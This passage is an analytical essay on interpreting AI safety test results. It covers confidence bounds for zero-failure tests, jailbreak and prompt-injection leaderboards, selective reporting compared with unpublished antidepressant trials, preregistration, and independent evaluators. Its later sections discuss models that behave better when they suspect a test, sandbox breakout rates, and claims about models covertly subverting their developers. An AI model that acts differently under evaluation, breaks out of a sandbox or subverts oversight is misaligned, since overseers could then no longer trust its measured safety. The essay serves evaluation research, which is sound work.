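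Tests can't measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two people may agree that a model has a 1% chance of giving a terrorist serious help, yet disagree about releasing it because they value its benefits differently or because one of them owns shares in the company. Safety frameworks are supposed to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this was still working by early 2026. He wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that formal tests no longer revealed much and that the release decision had come to depend on "holistic ad hoc conclusions". He still agreed with the release and thought every other company's system was worse.

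### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. A ledger would list a failure rate of 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

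When a test of 300 trials finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce no failures less than one time in 20. For any test without failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 1% is high for a popular product, because a million such requests a day would lead to 10,000 harmful answers. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

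The calculation also assumes that the 300 requests are independent and typical of what users send. If they are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model treats every wording alike, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, reported real zeros for two models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes testing each of four models with 1,500 attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

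The press release overstates the result when it says these last two models "did not fail once", because an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a field wouldn't have counted as a universal jailbreak.

Dividing 3 by 1,500 gives an upper bound of 0.2% for the share of such attacks that would be universal jailbreaks, but the bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. If no attack counted twice, the random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok and the expert-guided ones 77% of the time. Given this twelvefold difference on one model, a better team of attackers might not also get zero on the other two models.

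FAR.AI also puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol above $14,200, presumably the cost of its unsuccessful search. That search doesn't justify so high a minimum. If as many as 0.2% of attacks might work, an attacker would need 500 attempts on average, a third of the number FAR.AI made, which would cost about $4,700 at the same price per attack. The two models still did far better than Grok, where a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find, but FAR.AI warns that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure.

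### Two percent per attempt, or in 15?

Two models with similar prompt-injection rates in a ledger may not be equally safe, because the rates can measure different things. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's 2.3% figure for Gemini 4 Argon as the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. Another model's 2% might be the success rate of a single attempt.

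The first model resists each attempt with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

On the same terms, then, the comparison is 26% against 2.3%. Converted the other way, 2.3% within 15 attempts is about 0.16% per attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so a 2% success rate per attempt does not determine the success rate over 15 attempts. If every attack succeeds in the same 2% of situations, the rate over 15 attempts is still 2%. If each attack succeeds in a different 2% of situations, the rate is 15 × 2%, or 30%.

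Gray Swan's 15 different attacks should be closer to independent than 15 repeats of the same attack, but they may still exploit the same weakness. In the older Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have produced at least one success about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so the attempts were far from independent.

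Human attackers complicate this further, because someone who learns from each refusal will do better on later attempts than on the first. But *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models, so an attacker can begin with one that has already succeeded elsewhere. The paper gives two figures for the same set of agents tested in Gray Swan's Arena, one policy violation in every 25 chats and an attack success rate of 100%. A ledger could correctly copy either 4% or 100% for those agents. A keeper who converts one kind of rate into the other should label the result as an estimate.

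### The best of ten tests

A hypothetical developer runs ten tests, each with 100 harmful requests. The model's true failure rate is 5% on every test, so the results differ only by chance. The model fails 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 times, an average of 5%.

A developer might run several tests on a model, publish only the first, and truthfully report that the model failed on 2% of requests. A competitor might run a single test and report 4%. In a ledger, the first model would look twice as safe as the competitor's, although its average failure rate across all its tests was higher.

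A developer that can choose among ten tests doesn't need much luck to report a failure rate of 2% or less when the true rate is 5%. A single test with 100 requests has about a 12% chance of producing two failures or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

Publishing a margin of error wouldn't fix this. For 2 failures in 100 trials, the usual 95% interval is about 0.2% to 7%, but the calculation assumes that nobody picked the result because it was low. Even an honest developer can pick results this way. Its staff may decide that the other nine tests contained poor questions, because people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result.

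A ledger keeper may notice that a test in last year's system card is missing from this year's, but can't notice the omission of tests that no card has ever mentioned.

### What happened with antidepressants

*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In his worst case, the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the rest stay in researchers' drawers. Almost 30 years later, Rosenthal helped measure the problem in medicine.

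*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 trials covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. The researchers obtained the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of these trials, then looked for each trial in the medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
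|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the full data, by 32% overall and by as much as 69% for one drug. Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether researchers and sponsors had held the missing trials back or journals had rejected them.

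The 11 trials in the middle column are a warning to anyone who copies conclusions from system cards. They were published, so a count of missing results would not have included them, but the papers presented them more favourably than the FDA thought the data justified.

Turner and colleagues could measure this bias only because a regulator had kept records of unpublished trials. No public body appears to have a full list of the safety tests that AI developers have run, so nobody can work out how much the published results overstate the models' safety. The bias could be smaller than in medicine, because some developers publish many bad results, or much larger, because an AI company can run far more tests and choose which results to publish.

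### Could developers register tests in advance?

Medicine's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they see any results. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) lists it with reproducibility and peer review among the norms that work better at scale than trusting people's personal virtue.

An AI developer could file a short plan with a public registry for each safety test. The plan would specify the model version, the number of requests and attempts, the harness, and the score that would count as alarming. Later the developer would have to add the result or explain why there wasn't one. In the invented case above, readers would see ten plans and one result, and would know to ask about the other nine. If a ledger had an empty cell for a registered test, readers would also know that the company had at least considered running it.

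The biggest difficulty with registering tests in advance is that AI developers can run them so quickly. A drug trial needs patients and clinics and often takes years, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI company can send a model 100 requests in minutes, look at the results, and register only the tests it already knows the model will pass. To catch this, someone would have to search the company's logs for earlier runs, at least now and then.

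Developers also test unfinished models throughout training, and registering every run would make the useful entries hard to find. Registering only the tests that count towards a release decision would be enough, with one standing plan that applies to each new model until the developer changes it. Testers could still follow up anything odd, as long as they labelled the results exploratory. For dangerous subjects, the developer could file the plan with a government institute instead of publishing it.

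An incomplete registry can also mislead people. When the antidepressant study came out, Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins University, said that many studies still weren't being registered or reported. According to Paddock, she added that the average person had no idea that the American registry wasn't comprehensive.

In AI, registration looks worth trying for the few tests that a threshold decision depends on, if an auditor can inspect the logs. Without an auditor, it would mainly prevent careless omissions.

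### When the model suspects a test

Another reason Apollo Research doubts tests of finished models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness can improve a safety score without making the model safer.

Take an invented model that misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 40% of the test scenarios, testers will measure

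0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

Its successor is identical except that it recognises 80% of the scenarios, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. A ledger would show misbehaviour falling by more than half, even though behaviour in real use has not changed.

In Anthropic's sandbox results from 2026, the breakout rate fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, but suspicion of being tested also appeared unusually often in the newer model's output. Suppose that a model never breaks out when it suspects a test, and that the two models are equally likely to break out when they don't. For suspicion to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect a test in at least 85% of the scenarios, because 1 − 3.1/21 ≈ 0.85.

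If the suspicion was much rarer than that, a good part of the improvement was probably real. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of outputs that mention a test is a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised one. A ledger that lists a rate of misbehaviour should list this share next to it, if the developer gives one.

Research on models' internal workings might reveal suspicion that models don't express in their written output. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI engaged Goodfire, a company that does such research, as one of four evaluator groups in November 2026, but mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

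### Cotra's argument for evidence first

Several of the eight claims need someone inside the company to check them, so it was good news when the leading developers began to offer outside evaluators such access in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the discussion was premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) gives her own views rather than METR's and focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI systems.

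An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are far too vague to verify, and that no company has published claims that cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

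She concludes that the world first needs far more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement calls. Common technical standards, and a serious effort to verify that companies meet them, could then build on that evidence.

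Publication would also help companies copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that are rarely detailed enough. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could take part in setting standards. Rigorous evaluators would be easier to tell from friendly ones.

Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a design based on the thing she considered premature. Evaluators would work inside a company and try to verify or falsify its safety claims, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. thezvi lists the four claims that Apollo agreed to assess at OpenAI in November, all of them about models that covertly subvert their developers:

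- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are much more precise than "the risk is low". One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Confirming that claim is harder, because investigators who find no attempts can't be sure the monitoring would have caught them, and people will disagree about what counts as a strong test. So Cotra's objection still partly applies. But a written claim gives investigators something definite to look for, and they are free to publish the evidence they find. The two proposals therefore look more compatible than they did at first.

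How much evidence readers will see depends on Apollo's contract with OpenAI. Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. Redactions can seriously limit the evidence available to readers, as they did in METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

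Developers have a reason to withhold some of this information. Anthropic argues that such details could help its competitors speed up, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should take that argument seriously. It is weaker for monitoring methods and safety test results, which are closer to what Cotra wants companies to learn from one another.

Time is also a problem for her proposal. In her earlier essay, Cotra described how slowly science reaches agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report 94 years later. Cotra considers the loss of control an urgent danger and wants companies to keep slowing down voluntarily when necessary.

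Even without better science, an evaluator with access can already confirm some claims, such as whether a company paused a training run when it said it did or which snapshot produced a score. For harder questions, GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That pace would be slow for AI development, though fast for science. Each report would also give outsiders more detail to dispute than a verdict alone.

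### What ledgers do well

Ledger keepers can often show that something is wrong with a model, but they can't establish that it is safe. A reader needs all eight claims to hold before trusting a good score, but needs much less support to trust a bad one, because developers have little reason to invent a bad score, and weak elicitation or selective reporting would normally have made it look better. If the entry is accurate and the model hasn't changed, a high failure rate on a realistic test is worth taking seriously even when the developer's methods were poor.

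Results collected over time can also reveal a decline that a summary plays down, such as the fall in Anthropic's harmlessness rate between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. A ledger keeper who records the version of the test will not mistake a developer's stricter grading for a decline.

Contradictions are also easier to find when the figures are side by side. Many are probably slips, which a developer can correct within days if somebody points them out.

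Omissions are easiest to identify when a developer has promised to publish specific information. In its safety framework, OpenAI said it would maintain a public scorecard of its models' risk levels. *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* complained about what OpenAI had published for GPT-4o. An update five days later noted that OpenAI had released the model's system card with most of what Stein-Perlman wanted, but few details of the dangerous-capability tests. The timing doesn't prove that his complaint had any effect, but the episode shows that outsiders can use a company's promises to identify exactly what is missing, which is more useful to its critics than a general demand for openness.

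A ledger can also preserve figures that a developer might later change, such as a score on OpenAI's hub or a number in a system card. If California sues a developer over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a dated copy of the original page could be important evidence.
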